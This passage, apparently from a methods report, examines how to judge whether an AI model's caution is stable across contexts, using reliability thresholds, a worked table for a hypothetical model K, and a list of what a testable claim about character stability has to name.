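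| Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Nunnally's 0.90 for individual decisions, one fixed wording | 0.91 | Yes |
| Nunnally's 0.80 for basic research, any similar wording | 0.75 | No |
| "Excellent" according to Cicchetti | 0.91 | Yes |
| "Excellent" according to Koo and Li, for the whole interval | 0.86 to 0.95 | No |
| Above the 95th percentile of a simulated null (0.09) | 0.91 | Yes |
| Homework and medical scores within 0.3 of each other | −0.01 to 0.21 | Yes |
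| Homework and legal scores within 0.3 of each other | −0.51 to −0.29 | No |
| Average of at least 3.5 in every context | Lowest 95% limit is 3.72 | Yes |
| More cautious than the rival in every context | 3.8 against 4.0 on legal questions | No |
| Dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations | 0 in 300, so up to 1 in 100 | Not shown |

The first five rows describe how well the test separates all 40 models, so those results would be the same even if K were the most erratic of them. The drop from 0.91 to 0.75 comes from the wording. If each model's score shifts between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 0.04 of the observed variance of 0.25 counts as error instead of signal.

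The last five rows are about K itself, and their results differ because each row covers a different question. K's caution drops by about 0.4 on legal questions, which rules out the claim that it is equally cautious everywhere. A company that only needs a score of 3.5 can ignore the drop. A law firm choosing the more cautious of the two models should pick the rival. A hospital worried about dangerous advice needs about 3,000 conversations without any, instead of 300.

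### One threshold or many?

A single threshold for every model and trait would let buyers compare models without reading the methods, and it would prevent developers from picking whichever standard their model meets. Researchers currently have a lot of freedom in choosing a threshold. Zhao and colleagues, for example, justify their ICC cut-off of 0.10 partly by a convention for effect sizes and partly because it separates the higher values in their data from the many near zero. This is reasonable for exploring data, but a developer could use the same freedom to choose a cut-off that its own model passes.

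However, a developer could easily meet a fixed threshold without making the model's character more stable. Averaging more runs, adding very different models to the comparison or keeping the wording the same could each raise a reliability coefficient. The history of Nunnally's 0.70 also suggests that people will remember the number and forget what it was for.

A threshold of 0.80 for alpha would be much harder to meet for some traits than for others. Peterson (1994) found that the average alpha in published research on people ranged from 0.70 for values and beliefs to 0.82 for job satisfaction. For models, how much change is desirable also depends on the trait, since caution should probably vary with the stakes but honesty shouldn't.

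The case for separate standards is stronger than the case for a common threshold, provided the standards are set before the test. Results are comparable mostly because everyone reports the same quantities, and a common threshold adds little. Publishing the margin in advance provides accountability, preferably with a buyer or regulator choosing it rather than the developer. A shared minimum could still work as a first filter, much as Nunnally intended 0.70 for early research.

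### What a claim has to name

"K has a stable character" is too vague to test. A defensible claim specifies the trait, the conditions, the measure, the interval and the margin.

| Element | For model K | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Caution | K's warmth or honesty may behave differently |
| Conditions | Homework and medical questions, 20 wordings of each, temperature 1, a dated version of the model | K is less cautious on legal questions |
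| Measure | Difference between average ratings of K's answers | K's description of itself may not match its answers |
| Interval | −0.01 to 0.21 (90%) | The estimate of 0.10 alone doesn't show how large the change could be |
| Margin | 0.3 points, fixed before the test | Without it, nobody can say whether 0.21 is small |

The measure should include how the researcher handled refusals, and the conditions should include any system prompt or tools. If the claim is that K differs from other models, it also has to name them. A claim about rare behaviour needs the number of independent trials and an upper limit on the rate.

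The model version is one of the conditions of the claim, so the claim lapses when the developer updates the model. Repeating the test with the same margin would show whether it holds for the new version.
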